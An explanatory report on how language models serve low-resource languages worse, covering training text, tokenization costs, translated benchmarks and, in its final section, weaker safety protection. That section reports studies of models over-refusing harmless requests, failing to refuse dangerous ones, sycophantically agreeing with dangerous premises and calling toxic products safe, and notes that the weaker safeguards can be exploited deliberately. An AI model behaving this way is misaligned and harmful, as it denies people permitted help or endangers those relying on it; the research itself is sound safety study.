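# Harms of deploying language models without safeguards in low-resource languages: information, jobs and public benefits

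## The 2023 warning and what its terms mean

Language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words. Companies and public bodies use them to answer questions, translate, summarise and sort text. Most work best in English and a few other languages with a great deal of digital text, and less well in the thousands of languages with little. Researchers and civil-society groups worry about how this affects speakers of those languages when they get news or medical advice, or deal with an employer or a welfare office, through such a program.

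In *Lost in Translation*, Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia (2023) of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit, warned that "unthinking deployment" of language models "may impede" people who are trying to find information, get work or claim public benefits. They expected disparate impacts on people in the Global South, where many low-resource languages are spoken.

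"May impede" is a forecast. Nicholas and Bhatia did not count people who had lost a job or a benefit, and could hardly have done so in 2023, because much of the technology they had in mind was not yet in place. The part of their warning about information concerned systems that people were already using. By their account, language models ran inside search engines, translation apps, chatbots and the systems that social media companies use to find harmful posts. The parts about employment and public benefits concerned possible future uses. They wrote that vendors of software that scans CVs "soon may" adopt language models, and that governments "could" one day use them to allocate benefits or decide who is a refugee.

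"Unthinking" also has a fairly definite meaning. In the sentence just before the warning, Nicholas and Bhatia list using the models too widely, without safeguards, or for the wrong kinds of tasks. They objected to these uses rather than to the models themselves, and thought that better models might improve the exchange of information for billions of people. They also thought that the digital divide would deepen if companies released only products tuned for English and waited for other languages to catch up. They called both unthinking deployment and holding back "lose-lose".

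Their report is narrower than the warning sounds. It deals mainly with content analysis, which means extracting information, themes or concepts from existing text, for example to flag a post as hate speech or score a CV. Nicholas and Bhatia chose this subject partly because public debate had focused on chatbots and other programs that generate text. They added that many of the shortcomings they describe also apply to text generation. It is therefore fair to extend the warning to chatbots, but they developed their argument for a different use and with models that are now several generations old.

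### The terms

Nicholas and Bhatia define a *language model* as a mathematical function trained to predict text. Given the words "I was a bad student, I used to skip", it rates "class" as a likely continuation, "rope" as an unlikely one and "clamoring" as nearly impossible. Developers can reuse what a general model has learned about which words go together by training it a little further on a small set of examples, a step called fine-tuning, to make a spam detector or a CV scanner. A chatbot and a program that marks visa applications as doubtful may therefore share one underlying model, along with its faults.

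A *multilingual model* is a language model trained on text in many languages. Meta trained XLM-R, for example, on text in 100 languages. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, distinguishes massively multilingual models like XLM-R from regional models, which cover ten to twenty low-resource languages, and from models built for a single language. Large American firms develop most of the massively multilingual models, while universities, governments and nonprofits in the Global South develop the regional ones.

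A *low-resource language* is one with little good-quality digital text for training and testing models. Developers use two kinds of text. Unlabelled text is ordinary writing, such as Wikipedia articles, from which a model learns the general patterns of a language. Labelled text is text that people have annotated, such as messages that a speaker has marked as abusive or harmless. Developers need it to fit a model to a task and to test how well it performs. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much of each kind they have. It uses Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text and two large catalogues of datasets to measure labelled text.

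This sorting does not depend on the number of speakers. Joshi and colleagues showed how far the two can diverge by opening with a riddle about two unnamed official national languages. One has around 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while the other has around 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles.

Nicholas and Bhatia drew on this work for a ranking with five levels:

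| Level of resources | Examples | Number of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | English | 1 | 1.1 billion |
| High | Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Spanish | 6 | 2.7 billion |
| Medium | Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian, Portuguese, Vietnamese | Dozens | 2.7 billion |
| Low | Amharic, Swahili, Haitian Creole, Burmese, Telugu | Hundreds | 0.5 billion |
| Extremely low | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | Thousands | 1.1 billion |

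So a low-resource language can have many speakers. Tens of millions of West Africans speak Fula, which has few datasets. Guaraní, which most of Paraguay's roughly seven million people speak, has hardly any. Joshi and colleagues report 22 million speakers of Amharic and 18 million of Swahili, and put both languages in the third-lowest of their six classes.

Hindi's place in the table matters because much of the evidence gathered since 2023 comes from Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers and a medium level of resources. If a model fails in Hindi, it is reasonable to suspect that it fails at least as badly in Amharic or Haitian Creole, but this still has to be tested. A good result in Hindi is even weaker evidence about performance in Amharic, which has far less text available.

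The levels are rough and rest on datasets available in 2020. Nicholas and Bhatia call Assamese, a language of north-east India with fifteen million speakers, low-resource in one sentence and medium-resource in the next. Their two lowest levels cover 1.6 billion speakers, while the three lowest classes of Joshi and colleagues, which include much the same languages, cover 2.3 billion. A single label can also hide differences within a language. Arabic ranks high, but speakers of some varieties cannot understand each other, and online text does not represent all varieties equally.

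Some scholars dislike the term "low-resource" altogether. In *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, Mor (2025), a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that its neutral wording hides the political and economic history that left some languages without digital text, and encourages people to accept the gap as natural. Mor prefers "digitally marginalized languages". The historical objection is strong, but "low-resource" has an advantage when interpreting test results because it refers to something researchers can count.

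The *Global South* means the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, mostly of low or middle income. One example is Ethiopia, where Amharic is a major language. The overlap with low-resource languages is large but far from complete. Spanish speakers in Peru live in the Global South but speak a high-resource language, while speakers of Maltese and Cherokee, both low-resource languages, live mostly in rich countries. The warning does not distinguish between countries and languages, so evidence about a country is not necessarily evidence about the languages it covers.

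A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents, detects or repairs harm from a deployed system. Safeguards include technical measures, such as training a model to decline dangerous requests, as well as testing, human review, disclosure and law. Nicholas and Bhatia recommend several, including a right of appeal to a human reviewer who reads the applicant's language.

*Disparate impact* occurs when a practice that applies the same rule to everyone produces a worse outcome for one group. Suppose an employer's software rejects every applicant who scores below 60, but it misreads qualifications written in Swahili and gives those applicants lower scores. The cut-off is the same for everyone and nobody intended to exclude Swahili speakers, but they get fewer interviews. Disparate impact does not require intent, so the concept suits a technology whose faults are mostly accidental.

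### Asking a model and being assessed by one

The warning covers two different situations. In one, a person asks a model a question, such as when the polling station opens, whether a fever is dangerous in a baby, or how to apply for a pension. In the other, a model assesses the person, or something the person has written, on behalf of someone else. Nicholas and Bhatia's examples include assessing CVs, visa applications, benefits claims and applications for affordable housing.

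Someone who asks a model a question can see its answer. If the answer is garbled, she may notice and try again in another language or give up on the tool. The danger is an answer that is fluent but wrong. Someone who is assessed with a model may never learn that it was involved, and usually cannot choose to avoid it. If she is refused, she sees only the refusal and can try again only if the institution allows it.

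Statistics on AI use count only the people who make requests of it themselves. Every quarter, Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text or other content on request. In the second quarter of 2026, that share was 16.2 per cent in the Global South and 28.8 per cent in the Global North, according to a summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put the shares at 15.4 and 27.5 per cent one quarter earlier, so the gap is still widening.

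The average hides much lower use in the poorest countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives older figures, from April 2025, for the share of internet users who used ChatGPT: nearly 25 per cent in high-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. Few people in the poorest countries could therefore have received bad answers from ChatGPT by then.

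Neither set of figures separates users by language, so a Nigerian student who writes to a chatbot in English counts the same as one who writes in Hausa. Low use may also partly result from poor service, since people drop tools that work badly in their language. Microsoft credits some of the recent growth in Asia to models' improved ability in Asian languages, but the countries it singles out are South Korea, Thailand and Japan, which are not typical of places with low-resource languages. The figures also leave out people who do not use AI, and may not even own a phone, but whose application forms are scored by a program.

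### Three questions for every alleged harm

The warning combines a claim about which systems are in use, a claim about how well they work and a claim about what follows for people. Proof of one can easily pass for proof of all three. It helps to ask of each alleged harm:

1. Is a language model really in use there?
2. Does it serve speakers of these languages worse than it serves others?
3. Has anyone demonstrably lost information, work or money as a result?

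The terms "AI" and "algorithm" cover many systems besides language models, so it can be hard to tell whether a language model is in use. The World Bank finds that governments in lower-income countries rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI, mostly to support decisions, analyse geographical data and give early warning of hazards. It also discusses algorithms in Bangladesh that use mobile phone data to try to identify poor people for assistance. Such a system can do serious harm by wrongly passing over a family in need, but that harm would not be evidence of how language models handle Bengali. Plans and trials need the same caution, because people do not yet depend on them as services. The World Bank counts thousands of pilot projects in developing countries.

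To establish that a model serves some speakers worse, researchers have to compare its performance on the same task in two or more languages. A chatbot that gives the same wrong election date in Swahili and English misinforms its users, but that error doesn't show that it serves Swahili speakers worse. The comparison also has to reflect how people behave. Many speakers of low-resource languages can switch to a better-resourced one, so a gap between two languages in a test may overstate the gap between two groups of people. It may not overstate the gap for people who speak only the low-resource language.

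Loss is the hardest thing to show. A test can establish that a model answers a health question wrongly in Amharic, but the error causes harm only if someone asks that question, believes the answer and acts on it, when they would otherwise have found something better. Few studies examine whether this happens. The World Bank reports that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The promised benefits are therefore about as poorly documented as the harms.

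Popular accounts of the problem have not filled the gap in the evidence. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), an opinion article that shares its title with the CDT report, argues that speakers of languages such as Kurdish and Swahili are losing ground. It relies on press reports and the Stanford paper, describes its main economic consequences as things that could happen, and identifies nobody who lost a job or a payment. But the lack of named cases is weak evidence that no one has been hurt, because people turned down by an automated system seldom learn why, and people who act on bad advice may never find out that it was bad.

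## Why models work worse in languages with little digital text

Developers build a language model by collecting text, choosing a set of tokens to split it into, training one model on all of it and testing the result. A language with little digital text is at a disadvantage at every stage, and a problem at one stage often makes problems at the next stage worse.

### The text that developers collect

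Models learn mostly from the web, where English dominates. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) compares the number of people who speak each language with the number of web addresses in it. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses. Other languages of rich countries have plenty, while those of low- and middle-income countries have disproportionately few, even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, add that English is also overrepresented in the high-quality text that goes into leading models.

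*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) contrasts Javanese with Icelandic. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little content on the sites that matter for training, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal of such content. Khanna and Li scored 7,613 languages on two indices, one for a language's strength among its speakers and one for its presence online, and classed 27 per cent of them as "invisible giants". Despite the name, a language can be in this group without having millions of speakers, because it only has to score above the median on the first index and below the median on the second. The Javanese example is therefore better evidence than the percentage that a widely spoken language can have little digital text.

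The imbalance carries over into training data. Nicholas and Bhatia report that Google's mBERT, an early multilingual model, learned from 15.5 gigabytes of English and 10 megabytes of Yoruba, a Nigerian language, or about 1,500 times as much English as Yoruba. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison for current models. For example, Anthropic, a leading American developer, describes the training text for Claude Fable 5.1 in its *System Card* (2026) as a proprietary mix of web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, but doesn't break it down by language.

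When a language has little digital text, that text also tends to be poor. The clean text in a small language often comes from a few sources, such as Wikipedia, parliamentary proceedings and the Bible, which don't resemble how most people talk. For a while, entering the word "dog" into Google Translate two dozen times and translating it from Maori to English produced sentences about the return of Jesus. Some Wikipedia editions are also mostly machine-translated. Those in Cebuano and Waray, two languages of the Philippines, are among the largest by number of articles, mainly because a single bot translated most of the articles.

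The rest of the text is scraped from the web, and developers use an automatic classifier to sort the pages by language. The classifier learns each language from samples. If it has few good ones, it mislabels pages, which then become bad samples for the next classifier. Nicholas and Bhatia report that for many low-resource languages the label is wrong about 95 per cent of the time. Much of what remains is pornography, nonsense or the output of translation programs, whose mistakes the new model learns as if they were correct usage. English has plenty of junk too, but it does less damage because there is so much ordinary English text.

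Errors in sorting text by language also make the counts uncertain. Although Khanna and Li checked samples, they used automatic classifiers to identify languages, so their figures are probably least reliable for the smallest languages.

### How the text becomes tokens

A model reads and writes text as tokens, and its developer sets the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before training starts. A common method begins with single characters or bytes. A program finds the pair that occurs together most often in a large sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Recent models have vocabularies of roughly 100,000 to 260,000 tokens, shared among all languages.

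Because the sample is mostly English, most of the vocabulary is English words. Nicholas and Bhatia say that a multilingual vocabulary may include "riposte" but lack the everyday Spanish word "escritorio" (desk), and may lack an entire letter of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. The tokenizer, the program that splits text, then has to break the missing word into fragments. If the vocabulary barely covers a script, the tokenizer may have to split its letters into bytes, and an Amharic letter takes three bytes.

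Researchers measure the effect on translated sentences, so that the meaning stays the same while the language changes. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses 997 pairs of sentences for each language. For every pair it divides the number of tokens in language *L* by the number in English, and then takes the average:

$$R(L) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{tokens in sentence } i \text{ in } L}{\text{tokens in sentence } i \text{ in English}}$$

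A ratio of 2 means the same content takes twice as many tokens. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so processing the content also costs twice as much. Since a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, half as much content fits.

Suppose a charity runs an advice service on a model that costs $1 per million tokens and can take in 128,000 tokens at a time. A question and its answer take 1,000 tokens in English. The ratios below come from *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) for Bengali and Somide's *The African Language Tax* (2026) for the African languages. The price is invented, and is the same for every model to keep the arithmetic simple.

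| Language and tokenizer | Ratio to English | Cost of a million exchanges | Exchanges that fit at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | $1,000 | 128 |
| Bengali, GPT-4o | 1.56 | $1,560 | 82 |
| Median African language, GPT-5 | 1.88 | $1,880 | 68 |
| Bengali, Qwen2.5 or Mistral | 4.5 | $4,500 | 28 |
| Amharic, GPT-5 | 7.4 | $7,400 | 17 |
| Bambara in the N'Ko script, GPT-5 | 8.9 | $8,900 | 14 |

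Somide calculated the figures for Amharic and Bambara by dividing each language's tokens per word by English tokens per word. This gives the ratio for a whole text only if both versions have the same number of words. Amharic usually needs fewer words than English because it attaches subjects, objects and prepositions to other words. If an Amharic text had three quarters as many words as the English one, a ratio of 7.4 per word would come to about 5.6 for the text, which is still high. Somide also warns that software has trouble finding word boundaries in Amharic.

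The company supplying the model bills whoever runs the service, so the person asking a question in Amharic may never see the cost. She is more likely to notice slow answers, since a model writes one token at a time, or to find that a long conversation exceeds the model's length limit. A charity running the service may also decide it cannot afford to offer Amharic. Somide calculates costs for three imagined services, including a phone line that sorts patients by urgency, but these projections do not show that any organisation has dropped a language because of the price.

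The penalty has shrunk. Older studies found ratios of up to 15, and *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* found 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, on the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3. These figures are still cited, but *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) points out that the 15-fold figure predates the tokenizers now in use. By Somide's measure, the average for African languages fell from 3.31 on GPT-4's tokenizer to 2.38 on that of Gemma 4, Google's family of downloadable models. Every African language still needs more tokens than English on all eleven tokenizers in Somide's main comparison.

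Script accounts for much of the difference among smaller languages. Those written in Latin letters generally have lower ratios, and the ratio for Tamasheq, a Berber language of the Sahara, is much lower in Latin letters than in its own Tifinagh script. But Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with many accents, had the highest ratio on GPT-4o's tokenizer of any language in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*.

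It is less clear how much a bad split worsens the answers. Nicholas and Bhatia argue that it does, because fragments carry less meaning than whole words. Yet Gemini 2.0, a Google model, identified the topic of a text about as well in Amharic as in English, despite Amharic's very high ratio, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). Topic identification is an easy task, so this result doesn't settle the question, but it does mean that nobody can infer a model's accuracy from its token counts.

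### How languages compete and help one another

A multilingual model stores what it learns about every language in the same fixed set of adjustable values, called parameters. Beyond some point, each additional language leaves less room for the peculiarities of the others, a problem researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Nicholas and Bhatia point out that improving a model's Hindi may worsen its English. They also argue that a company that has to choose has a commercial reason to neglect languages whose speakers are poor or live outside its main markets, though this describes an incentive rather than an actual decision.

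Sharing a model across languages also lets it apply what it learns in one language to another, which is why developers build multilingual models. Suppose the Hindi training text never puts the word for "cold" near the word for "shawl". A model trained only on that text cannot learn that they are related. If a multilingual model's training text puts each Hindi word next to its English equivalent, and "cold" near "shawl" in English, the model can connect the Hindi words through English. Translated sentences provide direct links between languages, and borrowed words, numbers and web addresses provide clues when there are no translations. Researchers do not fully understand why this works as well as it does. The connections are more dependable for grammar than for tasks that need context.

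Text in one language helps a model most with similar languages. In one experiment that Nicholas and Bhatia cite, mBERT worked better in Swiss German than in Uyghur, although its developers had trained it on neither. The model could apply what it had learned from German to Swiss German, while Uyghur, a Turkic language of western China, has no close relative with much digital text and is written in several alphabets. Swahili and Amharic have a similar problem, since the languages most like them also have little digital text.

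In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family of models, greater size improved accuracy much less in African languages than in English. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared versions with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The main test set, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-choice exam questions per language, which professionals translated from a standard English test called MMLU. Accuracy rose from 55 to 82 per cent in English, but the average for 16 African languages rose only from 30 to 39 per cent, and guessing would give 25. If competition for space in the model were the main obstacle, the larger version should have helped the African languages a great deal. For this family at least, a shortage of good text seems a likelier explanation.

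Grimbly also used a translation program to put the African-language questions into English before eight of the smaller models answered them. Accuracy rose by nine points, so the models evidently had some of the knowledge but could not retrieve it when the questions were in African languages.

### What translation hides

When a language has too little original text, developers often use machine translation. They may translate English examples into the language and train the model on those, or translate the user's text into English and process it with an English model. Both methods replace local associations with English ones.

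Nicholas and Bhatia illustrate this with the Basque word "uso". It means "dove", which in English suggests peace, but Basque speakers also use it to insult a man's masculinity. A model trained on "uso" mainly as a translation of "dove" may interpret a message containing the word as gentle, even if the message calls for violence. Nicholas and Bhatia do not report a system that made this mistake, but their example shows that more translated text cannot solve the problem, because translations of English sentences about doves will not contain the insult.

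A translated test misses the same knowledge. Translating English questions about doves into Basque won't produce a question about the insult, so a model can get full marks without knowing it. In 2023 OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 26 languages using only translated tests, and the practice is still common. All of Grimbly's tests come from English, and AfriMMLU's Ewe, Lingala and Wolof questions were translated twice, first into French and then into each language.

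Such tests mostly measure whether a model can answer American exam questions in another language. They probably make models look better than they are in daily use, because they contain little about local law, crops or illnesses, and their professionally translated prose is tidier than a text message that mixes two languages. But translated tests can also make models look worse if a clumsy translation makes an easy question confusing or the scoring program is careless. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, some types of model gave the letter of their answer inside a longer phrase in an Indian language more than 40 per cent of the time. A program that expected only the letter would have marked those answers wrong.

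Tests that draw on local knowledge are a partial remedy. One such test, MILU, covers ten Indian languages and English. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0 per cent on it, compared with 94.0 per cent on a translated test in 42 languages. This is good evidence that the model's performance does not drop sharply when questions require knowledge of India. But the MILU average includes English, and it could hide a weak result in a language such as Odia.

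### How large the gap is now

The best models have nearly closed the gap with English on translated exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of advice for software developers, lists scores for current Claude models in 15 languages, each as a percentage of the same model's score in English. An older edition covers models up to Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. The strongest model was Fable 5.2 in the current edition and Opus 4 in the older one, and the Haiku models were the smallest in both.

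| Language | Opus 4 | Fable 5.2 | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 98.1 |
| Hindi | 96.7 | 99.4 | 80.1 | 96.6 |
| Bengali | 95.2 | 99.2 | 72.9 | 95.4 |
| Swahili | 89.5 | 99.2 | 64.7 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | 78.9 | 98.5 | 46.1 | 87.0 |

The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the two editions are not strictly comparable because they used different versions of the test. The newer scores also come from models set to reason for as long as they can, which costs more than ordinary use. They leave out up to 1.7 per cent of the questions because the model did not answer or a safety filter blocked them.

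Reporting a model's score as a percentage of its English score can also understate the gap users notice. Suppose Haiku 5.5 answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in English. At 87 per cent of that score, it would answer about 78 correctly in Yoruba, so its wrong answers would rise from 10 to 22. If Fable 5.2 answered 95 correctly in English, its wrong answers would rise only from five to between six and seven. A Yoruba speaker now gains more by switching to the better model than by switching to English.

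This is a problem for public bodies and charities with little money, which have good reasons to choose small models. In the poorest countries, a monthly package of five gigabytes of mobile data costs more than 15 per cent of an average person's budget. Mahler and colleagues therefore recommend "small AI", programs that run on ordinary phones with a weak connection. Some of these, such as a program that recognises crop diseases in photographs, hardly depend on language. For a program that answers questions, following this advice means less accurate answers. Downloadable models avoid the fee per token, but as the Bengali ratios show, some split the text into far more pieces, which takes up memory and slows the answer.

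Grimbly's results for downloadable models are much worse than Anthropic's for Haiku 5.5. In the main comparison, seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were about half as accurate in the African languages as in English. Three other models, which had been adapted by their developers for African languages, did no better than guessing, even on the English questions. They may have had trouble with the multiple-choice format, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model works well in African languages because it is described as adapted for them.

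An organisation might accept a weak model if staff could handle the questions it was unsure about. This works only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Grimbly compared randomly chosen pairs of right and wrong answers. The right answer had the higher confidence 82 per cent of the time in English and 60 per cent in the African languages; chance would give 50 per cent. To make no more errors than it makes in English, a model could answer only 7.6 per cent of the questions in the African languages, leaving the rest to staff. Even if its confidence scores perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, it could answer only about half.

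Models' confidence may be less reliable in African languages because the questions are harder for them, not because of the languages themselves. Their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy on hard questions in any language, and when Grimbly kept only English questions hard enough to lower accuracy to the level seen in African languages, the difference almost vanished. Staff who have to take over from a model face the same problem whatever the cause.

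The independent evidence on the largest commercial models covers versions that are several generations old. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* tested models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 on seven tasks in 14 African languages. Those two did fairly well, but every model scored higher in English than on average in the African languages. Results varied a good deal by task. Gemini 2.0 identified topics about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but translation was harder because a model has to write the language as well as read it. Neither that report nor Grimbly tested a model as strong as Fable 5.2, so the claim that the gap in Yoruba is down to 1.5 per cent rests on the developer's own measurements.

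The problem may shrink as models improve, but some of the progress so far has taken deliberate work. Yoruba gained more than any other language in Anthropic's tables, and the smallest current model does better in it than the strongest one did in 2025. When it opened an office in Bengaluru, Anthropic (2026) said that its models still performed better in English, and that a company-wide effort to select better training text in ten Indian languages had improved them. All ten languages have tens of millions of speakers, and India is Anthropic's second-largest market. Yoruba was not among the ten, so its gains must have come from general progress or from work that the announcement does not mention.

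Not every new model brings a large gain. In OpenAI's own tests in 2025, the reasoning version of GPT-5 was only marginally better than the earlier o3 in Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, according to *GPT-5*, an article in the translators' trade magazine MultiLingual.

High scores on exam questions also do not guarantee reliable service. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* says that tools remain unreliable in local communities despite official figures on language support, such as Meta's claim to recognise speech in 1,600 languages. It mentions mistranslated farming and medical advice. Reports of this kind cannot show how often such failures happen. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that "output quality varies by language."

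The gap has therefore become very small for one kind of task, in the strongest models, in the few larger languages for which developers publish scores. It remains wide in the downloadable models that Grimbly tested, and token costs are still higher almost everywhere. Most low-resource languages have no score. Anthropic's table omits Amharic, Fula and Guaraní, and the full test behind it covers only 42 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

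## Why safety training and filters protect some languages less

Exam scores don't measure whether a model warns someone who is about to mix two dangerous cleaning products, or declines to write slogans against a religious minority. Developers teach this behaviour separately from the ability to answer questions, and mostly with English examples, so a model may handle a language well and still protect its speakers poorly.

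### How developers build the protection

Safety training comes after a model has learned to predict text, when it still continues a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one. The developer first collects requests with suitable answers, such as a refusal to explain how to poison someone or a careful reply to a person who mentions suicide, and trains the model to produce similar answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to write answers that the second scores highly.

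Every step of safety training needs people who can write or judge answers in the language being trained. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a research review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), found that most methods rely on large annotated datasets that most languages lack. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, by Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), lists one well-known collection of comparisons between answers, from Anthropic, as English only. Companies may use more languages in their private data.

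In languages other than English, protection depends largely on how well safety training on English examples transfers. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise research that found safety training mainly helped languages already well represented in the text the model was first trained on. Training a model on a new language can also disrupt refusals it has already learned, which is a risk for universities and nonprofits that adapt models for neglected languages.

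Later corrections have the same problem. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, describe eight-language tests in which factual corrections made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. They warn that safety patches may likewise be "English-only upgrades".

A safety filter is a second safeguard, a separate model that checks the user's message before the chatbot answers and the answer before the user sees it, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. It learns from messages labelled as harmful or harmless. One recent filter nominally covers 17 languages and another 119, but their multilingual examples rely heavily on machine translation from English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

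Translation errors can remove the danger from a request. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of three Asian languages checked a widely used set of translated test requests. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and in another, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about stealing it. Similar errors in a filter's training data could teach it to block people who ask how to warm up a car. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that even filters trained for African languages did better on English.

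### How protection fails the person asking

Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot in Yoruba whether he can store drinking water in an empty pesticide drum. He needs a clear warning. The chatbot can fail him in five ways:

1. It does not register the danger, perhaps because nothing in its training connects the local name of the product with poison, and explains how to rinse the drum.
2. It registers the danger internally but answers as it would any household question.
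3. He adds that his neighbours all do this and it must be safe, and it agrees.
4. Its reply is too garbled to follow.
5. It refuses a harmless question, such as how to wash his hands after spraying, as if he had asked how to poison someone. This is over-refusal.

People who want dangerous answers can also exploit weaker protection on purpose, but all five failures can reach users who have no such aim.

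A model is most likely to miss dangers that are absent from its English examples. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a downloadable OpenAI model, writing in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Standard tests look for abusive language, so they can overlook such answers. Banerjee and colleagues report that small and medium-sized models with acceptable toxicity scores still produced text that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful.

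**Detecting danger without refusing.** A model may answer a dangerous request because it misses the danger, or because it detects the danger but answers anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to distinguish these cases, which look the same to a user, in three downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 572 dangerous and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of the dangerous requests in the ten languages with the most web text, 78.9 per cent in seven with less and 43.9 per cent in the six with the least. Each cell below gives the percentage of dangerous requests refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

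| Language | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 / 0.4 | 97.9 / 2.0 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
| Hindi | 66.3 / 3.4 | 92.7 / 1.4 | 67.0 / 1.2 |
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |

A model turns each request into a long list of numbers, *h(x)*. Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists for dangerous requests in the ten best-resourced languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction *v*, and it gives every new request *x* a danger score:

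$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{dangerous}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{dangerous}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

The score still separated dangerous requests from harmless ones in languages where refusals had dropped sharply. In most languages, a randomly chosen dangerous request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But in the languages with the least text, dangerous requests scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses.

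This matters for repair because moving a threshold takes much less work than collecting new training text. But the paper's title claims somewhat more than its results support. The results show that a complete lack of information about danger doesn't explain many of the failures, but the models still didn't refuse some requests when the researchers artificially raised the score. The requests were also machine-translated, and all three models are small.

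Gemma 2 refused much more consistently than the other two models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) examined the same three models in eight mostly well-resourced languages. In Llama and Qwen, the internal features that signal harm were entangled with those that identify the language, while in Gemma they were largely separate. That would fit Gemma's steadier refusals, but three models are too few to establish a connection.

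**Agreeing with a dangerous premise.** Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. Shah and colleagues measured it in six models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, using 38 languages and 33 topics, with 150 prompts per topic in each language. For every prompt they prepared two replies, one that affirmed the user's view and one that disagreed or declined. They then worked out the probability *p* that the model gave to each token *w* of a reply after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens, and averaged the logarithms over all *n* tokens:

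$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p(w_1) + \log p(w_2) + \dots + \log p(w_n)}{n}$$

If the affirming reply scored higher, they counted the case as sycophantic. This let them test languages in which a model can barely write.

The Mistral model's rate was 28.0 per cent in 19 high-resource languages, 52.8 per cent in 14 languages with less text, such as Hindi and Tamil, and 57.2 per cent in five that are almost absent from this kind of training, among them Khmer, Lao and Burmese. All six models did worse in the last group than in the first, by 11 to 36 percentage points. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, had almost the same rates in the middle group as in the first, probably because their developers had worked on the middle group's languages, but Sarvam-M's rate rose to 56.8 per cent in the last group.

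Dangerous topics got no extra protection. Qwen's gap between the first and last groups was 19.8 points on subjects such as illegal activities, compared with 18.2 points on neutral ones.

Choosing between two replies at random would give a rate of 50 per cent. Averages in the last group ran from 35 to 57 per cent, so the models had mostly lost their preference for the safer reply but gained little preference for agreeing. Several models passed 70 per cent on dangerous topics in languages like Khmer and Lao. The test does not show what replies the models would write themselves. Shah and colleagues blame the splitting of words into many tokens, but the languages with the most fragmented words also tend to have the least training text, so a correlation cannot separate the two possible causes.

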